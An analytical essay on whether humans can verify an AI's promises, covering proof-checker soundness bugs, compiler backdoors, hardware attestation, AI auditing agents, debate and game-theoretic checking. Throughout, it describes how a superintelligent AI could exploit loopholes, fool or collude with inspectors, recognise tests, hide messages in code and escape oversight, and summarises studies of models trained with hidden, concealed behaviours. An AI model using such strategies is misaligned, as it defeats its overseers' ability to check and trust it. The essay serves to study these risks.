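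In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for errors in proof assistants. The search found seven soundness errors in Rocq but only less serious errors in Lean's official kernel. Later that year, people using newer models found soundness errors in Lean too. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The error could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, which Lean's recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs prevents.

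Six days later, Lean's developers fixed an error that could defeat that procedure as well. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains the case in an article excerpted by skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's official kernel failed to check one part of the proof. An independently written checker, nanoda, checked that part but wrongly accepted it because of a different error. Nanoda's developers had fixed their error a week before anyone reported Lean's, so only an older copy of nanoda accepted the proof.

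De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, because the false proof needed two unrelated errors. Lean lists several kernels written in different programming languages and runs a public contest that ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. But the checkers are not fully independent. One of them, lean4lean, shared the July error because its developers had copied the relevant part from the official kernel's design.

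In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs. People who write checkers separately can make the same mistake, as human code reviewers can.

These discoveries show that kernels that experts had trusted for years contained errors, and that AIs are now good at finding them. A superintelligence might know of others that nobody has reported. Humans can reduce this risk by using a simpler logic with a shorter checker, closer in length to the five pages of C that Necula and Lee needed. They could also write a new checker after the AI hands over its proof. The AI could not have examined that checker for errors to exploit, though it might predict errors that programmers commonly make.

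### The tools beneath the checker

A correct checker can give wrong answers if the software it runs on is faulty. One of the three September errors was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory, rather than in its kernel. The runtime counted references to each object with a 32-bit number, which a specially built proof could push past its maximum on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The resulting corruption led the kernel to accept a contradiction. Checkers that did not use this runtime were unaffected.

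Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean also accepted a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, again outside the kernel.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a more deliberate attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. It works through a compiler:

1. The attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
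2. The attacker also makes it recognise its own source code, and add both alterations to the new compiler it produces.
3. The attacker compiles the altered compiler and then restores the original, clean source code.

From then on, every new copy of the compiler contains the attack, but the source code of the compiler and the login program does not, so a reader cannot find it there. The same attack could make a compiled proof checker accept one particular false proof.

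David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated source to check a suspect compiler that was supposedly built by compiling its own source code with itself. The tester compiles that source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The resulting compiler and the suspect one may contain different instructions, but they should behave identically, so the final output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. If it does, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code.

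The second compiler can have faults, as long as it does not contain the same attack. The method also requires that compiling the same text always gives the same output. A match doesn't show that the source code is free of malicious code, so somebody still has to read it or prove it correct. The method also does not protect humans if an AI has already corrupted both compilers or the processors they run on. Humans are therefore better off preparing their tools before an AI can tamper with them, and keeping copies on old or very simple hardware.

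### What the theorem leaves out

The proof about the reserve account has a flaw that no checker would report. Many programs store quantities as 64-bit numbers that cannot be negative. If the balance is 150 and the routine tries to spend 200, the subtraction wraps around to about 18 billion billion. That is more than 100, so the routine approves the payment and records the result as the new balance. The theorem remains true, since the recorded balance never falls below 100, but the money is gone. The policy should have required that the routine never spend more than the account contains.

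Similar gaps appear in professional work. An article quoted by jmason.ie (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the application's code. They did find one error in Lean's runtime, and a way to make the program stop working, which the proof had not excluded because nobody had written that requirement into the specification. In Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critic of the company Cryspen reports two errors in the mathematical specification behind its verified encryption software. When a specification is wrong, a proof that the code matches it establishes the wrong thing. (Cryspen and Symbolic Software were in a public dispute, and this is one side's account.)

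Two failures in cryptocurrency show how a bug differs from a gap between the code and its purpose. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. In 2016 an attacker noticed that the program paid withdrawals before reducing the member's balance. Each payment triggered the attacker's own code, which requested another withdrawal while the old balance still stood. This repeated until about $50 million had left the fund. The requirement that no member withdraw more than they own is easy to state exactly, and any attempt to prove that the code met this requirement would have failed at the faulty line.

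Even a flawless proof of Terra's code would not have protected holders of its currency, UST, which was supposed to be worth one dollar. The program let holders exchange each UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA. When confidence fell in 2022, many holders did so at once. This created huge quantities of new LUNA, whose price collapsed, and about $45 billion in market value disappeared within a week. The program had carried out its exchange rule as written, but UST's dollar value depended on people wanting to own LUNA, which no proof about the code could guarantee.

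A promise to treat humans well is much closer to Terra's peg than to the DAO's withdrawal rule. A first attempt at a formal statement might be that, for every possible history *h* after the agreed date,

humans' resources in *h* ≥ one tenth of all resources in *h*.

Each term needs a definition that a superintelligence can't exploit. If resources are measured by mass, humans might receive their tenth as gas in a part of space they can't reach. If digital minds count as human, the AI could create some that share its goals and give them the tenth. If humans only have to own the resources, the AI might keep the promise and then persuade them to give everything back. A definition that excludes persuasion has to distinguish it from good advice.

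A proof about a program's text can establish only how the program's outputs relate to its inputs. To cover what happens to humans, the theorem must include a mathematical model of the world, which the checker takes as given. If the AI can influence the sensors that supply its inputs, it may satisfy the theorem by making humans appear prosperous.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good reason to object that nobody knows a provable theorem that amounts to an AI being good for everyone. An AI could cheat without a false proof if it found a loophole in a true theorem, and it would probably be better than humans at finding such loopholes. Humans could ask for proof of a narrower promise, such as that a program never signs a transfer from a certain account or that it releases a decryption key on a certain date. They would have to judge for themselves whether the account or the key will still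 be worth anything, as Terra's investors had to judge LUNA's value.

### Whether the proved program is the one running

An AI could prove a theorem about one program and then run another. Hardware attestation can detect this. The processor holds a secret key from its manufacturer and calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads. If anyone alters the software, the fingerprint changes. The processor signs the fingerprint with its key, and a remote reader compares the signed fingerprint with that of the program they approved.

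In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode that supports attestation slowed typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 processors by less than 7%. But attestation is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD processors, by reading the traffic between processor and memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Somebody with such a key can sign a fingerprint for software that isn't running. An AI that owned its data centres could do the same, and might also control the factory that made the chips.

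Cryptographic proofs of inference can be checked without trusting the hardware that ran the model. The AI first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a short proof that those weights produced the answer from the given input. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019.

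Proving a model's run takes far longer than the run itself, which normally takes seconds or less. At 15 minutes per proof, a model that made 1,000 decisions a day would need more than ten proving machines running constantly. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours per proof on the same equipment. A short spending routine would take much less time to prove, which is another reason to put the promise in such a routine.

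Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems prove a version of the calculation with rounded numbers. They construct an interactive proof that the claimed output is close to the exact one, even though both parties' calculations are approximate. Their result is theoretical and concerns whether a calculation is accurate. Someone would still have to show that the network behaves as promised.

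Neither attestation nor a proof of inference can show that the AI is running nothing else. It could run the approved program on one machine, and prove this perfectly, while an unapproved program on another machine takes the reserve. Humans are safe from this only if the reserve cannot move without the approved program, for example when a program on a public ledger holds the money.

The DAO held its money in this way, and anyone could confirm which program controlled it. After the theft, most of the people running Ethereum's computers switched to a new version of the ledger that returned the money to investors. So the program controlled the fund only as long as the network's operators accepted the outcome. An AI that came to control most of those computers could switch to a version of the ledger in which the reserve belonged to it.

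## AI inspectors and the question of who checks them

Nobody can yet prove that a large trained network will keep a commitment, so any assurance that it will has to rest on judgement. People could ask another AI to inspect the network, and it might read the code and weights much faster than they can and notice more. But it would give them an opinion rather than a proof, and they would need some reason to believe it.

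### The regress of verifiers

An inspector's report is useful only if the inspector is competent and honest. A second inspector could examine the first, but the same doubts apply to the second and to every inspector after it. Gumbau Mezquita relied partly on this regress in arguing that nobody can certify a general AI. The regress stops if humans can themselves check one of the inspectors, or if they have a long record of its verdicts in cases where they knew the answer.

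The most useful inspectors will probably be the hardest for humans to check, because an AI that understands a superintelligence's weights is likely to be a large trained network too, and may have to be far more capable than the AI it examines. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that people, with about 86 billion neurons each, still mostly fail to understand the nervous system of a roundworm with 302, despite years of work on emulating it. The comparison probably exaggerates how much more capable an inspector must be, since an AI's inspectors would know the exact strength of every connection and could run as many copies of the AI as they liked.

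The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* considers an AI that offers humans tools and theories for analysing its weights. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not tell whether these were real. An AI that is not yet very intelligent may be wrong about how it will make decisions as a superintelligence, and a very intelligent one could probably fool its users. They add that an AI clever enough to design robust safeguards could also make them easy to bypass later.

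This is a good reason to distrust a tool that only gives verdicts, but not to distrust one whose results humans can confirm. If the AI's tool produces an input that makes a program take the reserve, humans can run the program on that input and see what happens. If it produces a proof, they can test the proof with a checker they wrote themselves. Humans can therefore accept evidence against a program from any source. But they can't confirm a report that the tool found nothing in the same way, and a dishonest AI would want its tool to give that report.

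### Deals between the inspector and the inspected

Even a competent inspector might side with the AI it inspects. In item 35 of *AGI Ruin*, an inspector approves a nanotechnology design in return for a share of the proceeds. Yudkowsky also gives a version without any unusual decision theory, in which the designer hides code in its design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the inspector. The superhuman inspector sees what the code will do and approves the design, while humans see nothing wrong.

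*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers it plausible that AIs could establish trust by inspecting each other's code. It rejects the objection that the two AIs have no loyalty to each other either. According to that objection, if AIs in such situations must betray somebody, the victim would often be another AI by chance alone, and humans can raise those odds because they choose where and under what conditions to run the AIs.

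In both of Yudkowsky's versions, however, the inspector has to establish that some code will do what the designer wants the inspector to believe it will do. That is the same kind of task as checking a promise to humans, and most of the obstacles to it also affect AIs. An inspector can safely make the deal only if it can read other AIs' programs well enough to rely on them. The same ability would let it tell humans whether a promise is good, but would also let it make a dangerous deal of its own.

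Finding a flaw is easier than verifying a commitment, because it takes only one example, while verification means ruling out every exception. An AI could therefore become good at finding flaws well before it could rely on another AI's promise, and during that time humans could reward it for every flaw they could confirm. But they cannot count on this period lasting. Yudkowsky writes of AIs reasoning about probability distributions over each other's code, and an inspector that expected to gain half the universe might take a considerable gamble on another AI's promise.

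### Weaker inspectors and chains of trust

Humans could use inspectors too weak to take part in such a deal. But weak inspectors are easier to deceive, and weakness alone does not make a trained network readable, as Claude 3.5 Haiku shows.

The inspectors could also come from a different developer. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran alignment tests on each other's leading public models, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. Outsiders can evidently notice things that a model's makers have missed. These tests did not cover whether an AI from one company would refuse a deal with an AI from another.

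Humans might also build trust in small steps, by checking a weak AI themselves and having each AI check a slightly stronger one. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a similar network of trust between AIs. One AI trusts a second because they share many components, and the second trusts a third because they have a shared history, so the first and third can verify agreements through the second. The post calls the path from this sketch to a practical arrangement "shaky".

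When each AI in a chain checks the next, small errors add up. If each check is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten checks in a ten-step chain are right only about 60% of the time. At 99% per check, the figure is about 90%. Reliability could fall further if one AI is dishonest, since it could approve a dishonest successor, which could then do the same. Replacing one long step with several short ones helps only if each short step can be checked much more reliably than the long one.

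The post also considers a central arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the parties, built only to verify commitments. If several parties built it together, each could watch for the others trying to bias it. The cost might exceed what the parties would gain from their agreements, although they might need the arbitrator only until they had settled the most important ones. Humans could start such a project while they still had control, but they would then depend on a system much more capable than themselves and would have to trust how they had trained it.

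### How often auditing agents find planted behaviour

A record of an AI inspector's past verdicts is easier to obtain, because researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a model, ask the inspector to find it, and count the successes. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported results for three such inspectors.

One was an investigator that could talk to the target, search its training data and use tools for reading its activations. It examined the model with a hidden objective that three of four human teams had exposed. Single runs found the objective 13% of the time, partly because the investigator tended to fixate on its early ideas. When another process pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic's researchers had used this model while developing the investigator, so the rate could be lower on an unfamiliar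 model.

A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent searched for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of conversations with a target model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts that a human had to review.

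A reader who commented on the post was concerned that all three agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberate underperformance on research tasks and cheating on programming tests. The reader proposed having the altered models audit their own copies, which would be useful for measuring whether an AI reports a fault it shares.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, makes ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another model to write many varied openings, which the target continues as plain text, outside the usual conversation format.

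One of the behaviours resembles a promise broken under one specific condition, since the target model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, but did much better with a tool that makes the target write the *user's* side of a conversation. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different laboratories. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

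The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Success on these targets averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A dishonest AI would resemble these targets more than the easy ones. All 56 targets may still be easier than a real case, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, while a bad intention that developed during ordinary training might be more diffuse.

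These success rates do not measure false alarms. An investigator that must always make ten guesses will make ten even about a model with nothing to hide. False leads caused trouble in the experiments. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the target then often admitted to faults it did not have. Investigators with this tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time, less often than those with no tool.

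Neither set of experiments tested a weak inspector on a stronger AI. A good score also can't show that an inspector is honest, since an inspector that planned to make a deal could report every planted behaviour and keep quiet only about the real one. Humans can make this harder by mixing real cases with planted ones, so that staying silent risks failing a test. But an AI that can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario, may be able to tell which cases are real.

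### Language models as readers of code

Auditing agents mostly study how a trained model behaves. When a promise is written in source code, a language model can read the code directly, which earlier programs did very badly. In a 2013 open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, participants submitted programs that received each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing this code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to run their opponents instead of analysing their code.

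Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, predicted correctly for 87.6% of the programs in their original form, and for 88.0% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. When they also replaced the names of functions and variables with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell to 84.2%, so it misjudged about 38 programs.

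Because this drop is small, humans could remove comments and replace names before the inspector sees the code and lose little accuracy. A dishonest author can easily use comments and names to mislead a reader, or to leave a message for an inspector that might accept a deal. The program's logic could still contain a message, and replacing names is a far milder change than the cryptographic obfuscation that can defeat every efficient reader.

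The task was also much easier than checking a commitment. The researchers found the right answers by running each program for ten rounds, and a human could have done the same without reading any code. But a commitment covers situations that nobody can test in advance. Models from 2026 would probably score higher, but even a 1% error rate would be a serious problem if the AI could choose which program to submit.

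In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some had instructions to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, others to deceive when it was to their advantage, and others simply to maximise their score. The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead its reader, yet they did not score substantially better than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

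These agents met ten times and could respond to earlier meetings, so the threat of retaliation may explain some of their restraint. Their programs also read the opponent's code much less after the first meeting, as the agents learned from the results.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models in a similar way, as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's program. The model reads the program, writes a reply in code, and improves it using test results and game scores. This worked in several simple coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering game. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so the experiments provide little evidence about readers whose opponents want to deceive them. The method also requires each player to express its whole strategy as source code, because another player cannot interpret a neural network's weights.

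### Inspectors that fail together

If one inspector is unreliable, humans can use several. Suppose each of three inspectors misses 10% of the AIs that would break their promise. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss any one of these AIs is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that something makes all three fail together, and that otherwise they err independently as before. The probability that all three miss a promise-breaker is then

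0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%. That is roughly 50 times as high as before, and almost all of it comes from the shared failure. Seven more inspectors of the same kind would reduce it only to 5.0%. Humans would gain far more from finding out what the inspectors have in common than from adding to their number.

AI inspectors, like human code reviewers, have a lot in common with one another. Copies of one model almost certainly share its blind spots, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Results from Anthropic's investigator give some idea of the effect. A single run succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling many runs raised the success rate to about 43%, which is the chance that at least one of four independent runs would succeed. Shared blind spots may not be the only reason the gain was this small, because the pooling process also had to recognise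 the right finding.

Direct evidence about models from different companies is thin. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI look for errors in tests of AI agents. Every model missed the same flaw, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", even with summaries of how agents had handled the tests. One such case proves little, since inspectors that each miss many flaws will sometimes miss the same one by chance. (Gemini 3.0 Flash identified fewer than half of the known flaws exactly when it worked from the test definitions alone.)

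The kind of deal Yudkowsky describes could also make inspectors fail together. If the AI offers the same terms to all three inspectors and one has reason to accept, the others probably do too.

### Setting AIs to argue with each other

Humans can have two AIs argue against each other and judge the argument, instead of asking inspectors for separate opinions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Suppose that recognising a broken promise takes human judgement. One AI claims that none of 1,048,576 payments broke a promise, and its opponent says that one did.

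1. The AI divides the payments into two halves and claims that each half is clean.
2. The opponent chooses the half that it says contains the violation.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds a single payment is left.
4. A human judges that payment, and the winner receives a reward.

The opponent can lead the human to a violation if there is one; otherwise, every choice leads to a clean payment and the opponent loses. The human judges only one payment out of more than a million. Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover.

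Perfect play requires unlimited computing power, so real debaters can fail to find the flaw in a false argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater who claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. A fast test shows that the claim is false but does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is wrong but cannot work out which, so it will probably challenge a range without a factor and lose. Beth Barnes described such "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after they had come up in practice debates. An AI could argue in the same way that no input triggers its program, dividing the possible inputs into groups when the opponent cannot work out which group contains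 the trigger.

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, which nobody can do for a trained network.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the arguments short. A prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one a human can judge. The prover earns rewards for correctly pointing out errors in the estimates. In the example of the two primes, the estimator can give each range an equal probability of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either,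 so it cannot point to any estimate that is far off, and it earns almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's average reward low. An honest prover is sure of a better result only if it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance of ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error.)

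A promise to do something in every circumstance is much less stable. The claim that all of *q* parts are clean fails if any one of them fails, so its ρ is *q*, the highest possible value. For the 20 rounds of halving, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. The estimator's work grows with the square of the required precision, which here means a factor of more than four trillion. Examining all the payments would take far less work. A better protocol may exist, but this one saves no work on such claims.

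Debate works much better when the argument has only a few steps. For example, the claims "only this routine can spend the reserve" and "this routine never spends it" together imply the promise that the reserve is never spent, and a debate about them could be short. Debate is therefore most useful for programs that humans already had the best chance of checking, though it could also help with less exact promises that depend on many separate pieces of evidence.

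An AI might also refuse to debate if it had to reveal its plans or methods to a rival. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives an impossibility result for debates in which one side hides its evidence from both the opponent and the judge, and the honest opponent has limited computing power. An AI with valuable secrets may therefore have to reveal some of them to be believed.

In experiments where language models both argue and judge, debate has made answers to standard questions somewhat more accurate. The theorems, however, apply to debaters that want to win. Humans can encourage that motive while they train both sides and control the rewards, but not in an AI that arrives already trained. Two debaters that expected to gain more from deceiving humans than from winning could agree in advance that the honest side would lose. Each would then have to trust the other to share the gains,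 so the deal would again depend on whether AIs can verify each other's commitments.

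## What imperfect checking is worth when deciding on a deal

Humans can rarely prove that an AI will keep its word, and AI inspectors make mistakes, so most decisions about deals would depend on checks that are sometimes wrong. Under Premise 1 of the argument, a party must be able to tell those who will keep a promise from those who will break it. How accurately the party must tell them apart depends on the stakes and on how the other side responds to being checked.

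### Buying a used car

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a buyer who values a working car at $10,000 and a broken one at nothing. The salesman knows whether his car works. He asks for $8,000 and insists that it does. If *p* is the probability that the car works, it is worth $10,000 × *p* to the buyer on average, so he should accept only if *p* is above 80%.

Suppose half the cars on the market work. A buyer who doesn't check loses $3,000 per purchase on average. Now suppose there is a test that every working car passes, and that a fraction *f* of broken cars also pass. The share of passing cars that work is

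0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*f*) = 1 / (1 + *f*),

which is above 80% if *f* is below 25%. The test can therefore miss almost a quarter of broken cars and still be good enough. If it misses one in ten, the buyer gains $600 on average per car tested, compared with $1,000 for a perfect test.

The required accuracy also depends on what fraction of the cars work. If nine in ten do, the buyer doesn't need a test. If only one in ten does, the test must pass fewer than one in 36 of the broken cars. Nobody has comparable figures for AIs that promise to share the future. If promise-keepers are as rare as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a test would have to be extremely accurate.

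A buyer who refuses the car keeps the $8,000, but refusing a deal with an AI may be dangerous if a reckless competitor is about to build another AI. Suppose refusing leaves humans a 10% chance of a good future, and a broken promise leaves them none. They should accept if the AI is more than 10% likely to keep its promise. Having no good alternative lowers the confidence a buyer needs, although, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, convincing yourself you have no other option doesn't make the car work. A seller who knows the buyer needs less confidence also has less reason to be honest.

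### Sellers who adapt to the test

These calculations assume that sellers ignore the test. Dishonest sellers might learn what it looks for and repair only those faults. If *f* rises from 10% to 60% as a result, only about 63% of passing cars work, and the buyer loses $1,400 on average per car tested. Even if the test still misses only one broken car in ten, just 53% of passing cars work once broken cars make up 90% of the market.

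According to the supplement, a realistic AI would probably resemble a salesman who is honest only with mechanics. For such a salesman, the share of cars that work depends on who is buying, so average success rates are a poor guide to *f*. In AuditBench, for example, auditing agents found some hidden behaviours far more often than others, and a dishonest AI would choose one that they seldom find.

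The buyer can also benefit when the salesman adapts to a test. If the test is likely to expose a broken car, the salesman may bring a working one.

### When keeping the promise pays

Suppose an AI can choose whether to bind itself to a deal before humans check it. If it keeps the deal, it gets G. If it breaks the deal without humans noticing in time, it gets G + B, where B is the extra gain from cheating. If humans catch beforehand that it would cheat, they refuse the deal and it gets nothing. Let *d* be the probability that they catch a program that would cheat.

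- Keeping the deal yields G.
- Planning to break it yields (1 − *d*)(G + B) on average.

Keeping the deal is at least as good for the AI as cheating if *d* is at least B/(G + B). If the deal gives the AI a tenth of all resources and cheating would give it everything, B is nine times G and humans need a detection rate of 90%. If the AI keeps nine tenths and promises humans the rest, B is a ninth of G and a detection rate of 10% is enough. Humans can therefore make up for a weak check by asking for less, even if the AI has no sense of honour.

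This result depends on several assumptions:

- **The AI values resources in proportion to their amount.** An AI that would be almost as satisfied with half of everything as with all of it has less reason to cheat.
- **Honest programs always pass.** If a fifth of them fail, the required detection rates rise from 90% to 92% and from 10% to 28%.
- **An AI that fails gets nothing.** Suppose it would still have an even chance of seizing everything. The 10% threshold then rises to 20%. An AI offered only a tenth would prefer to take its chances, whatever the detection rate.
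- **Humans check before they give up anything they cannot take back, and they refuse any AI that fails.** If the AI expects them to go ahead anyway, the check gives it no reason to be honest.
- **The AI knows the detection rate.** If it underestimates the rate, it may try to cheat even when keeping the deal would pay.
- **The AI can bind what it will later become.** If it is wrong about this, it may choose honestly and still break the promise.

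The relevant *d* is the chance of catching the best-disguised cheating program the AI can write. Adding inspectors may raise *d* only slightly, because they tend to miss the same things.

### Checking only some of the time

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a check that is always right but costs money. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble ends up with $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without a check, she expects to lose her savings, so she declines. But for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and find out what it will do.

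This makes a new equilibrium possible, in which Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Five sixths is B/(G + B) when G is 25 and B is 125. Bobble supplies a dishonest AI 7% of the time. At that rate, checking saves Alice an average of $7,000 compared with blind trust, which equals the programmer's fee. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, but she still loses her savings about 1.2% of the time.

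A cheaper check makes Bobble cheat less, but it doesn't make Alice check more often. If the check cost $1,000, Bobble would supply a dishonest AI only 1% of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, Alice would walk away without checking. The old outcome also remains an equilibrium at $7,000, because if Alice is sufficiently sure that Bobble will cheat, she won't pay for a check, and Bobble then has no reason to become honest.

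Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI cannot tell when it is in the sandbox, or cannot act on that knowledge. Current models sometimes recognise tests and behave better because of it, so a real check would be less reliable. An AI that makes random choices is also harder to check, because one run doesn't reveal what it will do in the next. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) analyses such AIs and considers partial trust, a smaller deal in which both sides gain 10 if the AI cooperates and Alice loses 25 to its owner if it defects. The formula gives a required detection rate of 60% for this deal, compared with 83% for Alice's whole account. An owner who wants her trust could also make the AI easier to understand or pay part of the cost of checking it.

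Even an honest party may refuse to be checked. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. One has a strong army and could prove it by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover where it is vulnerable to a surprise attack. It refuses, the other country underestimates it, and they go to war. An honest AI might similarly hide its weights from humans who could use them to alter it. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side reveal its secrets only if the other has made a suitable commitment about how it will use them. This would work for the AI only if it could check the humans' commitment.

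### Cooperation on partial information

Agents can sometimes cooperate even if they cannot read each other's full programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, modify program equilibrium so that each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, so the reader cannot tell apart two opponents that produce the same one.

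Their version of DupocBot assigns probabilities to the programs its opponent might be. It looks for a proof that each program would cooperate, adds up the probabilities of those it finds proofs for, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level of caution. For example, if the total is 70%, it cooperates when the level is 60% and defects when it is 80%. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can cooperate with an opponent that defects, because the actual opponent may be among the other 30%.

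Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information is useless if both players can make undetectable deviations, meaning that a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. The replacement doesn't change how the opponent responds, so the player gains by defecting, just as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If neither player chooses its program at random, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome. Black-box tests have this weakness on every untested input, so they discourage cheating only if the AI cannot tell real situations from tests.

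The experiments used eight simple programs, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each player earned 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 3 and the other lost 1. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. They compared information based on how programs behave with information based on how similar their code is. They also simulated populations in which the programs that earned more became more common.

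At each level of caution, full cooperation appeared abruptly once transparency reached a threshold. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for information about code. With a caution of 0.8, the threshold for behavioural information was 0.48, and at 0.47 every equilibrium was still mutual defection. Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it. Programs with a caution of 1, which demand certainty, needed full transparency.

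We can infer little from these figures about how much humans would need to know about a real AI. All eight programs were fixed in advance, whereas a dishonest AI could write a ninth that looked like DupocBot but defected. Some of the results also depend on an assumed answer to an open question about the length of proofs. With the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The experiments do show that readers who demand certainty can need far more information before they cooperate than readers willing to take some risk.

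Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation to represent collusion between AIs that are supposed to check each other. Two AIs built on the same base model might know enough about each other to collude without reading each other's weights. They could then make the kind of deal described in *AGI Ruin* before either could fully verify the other.

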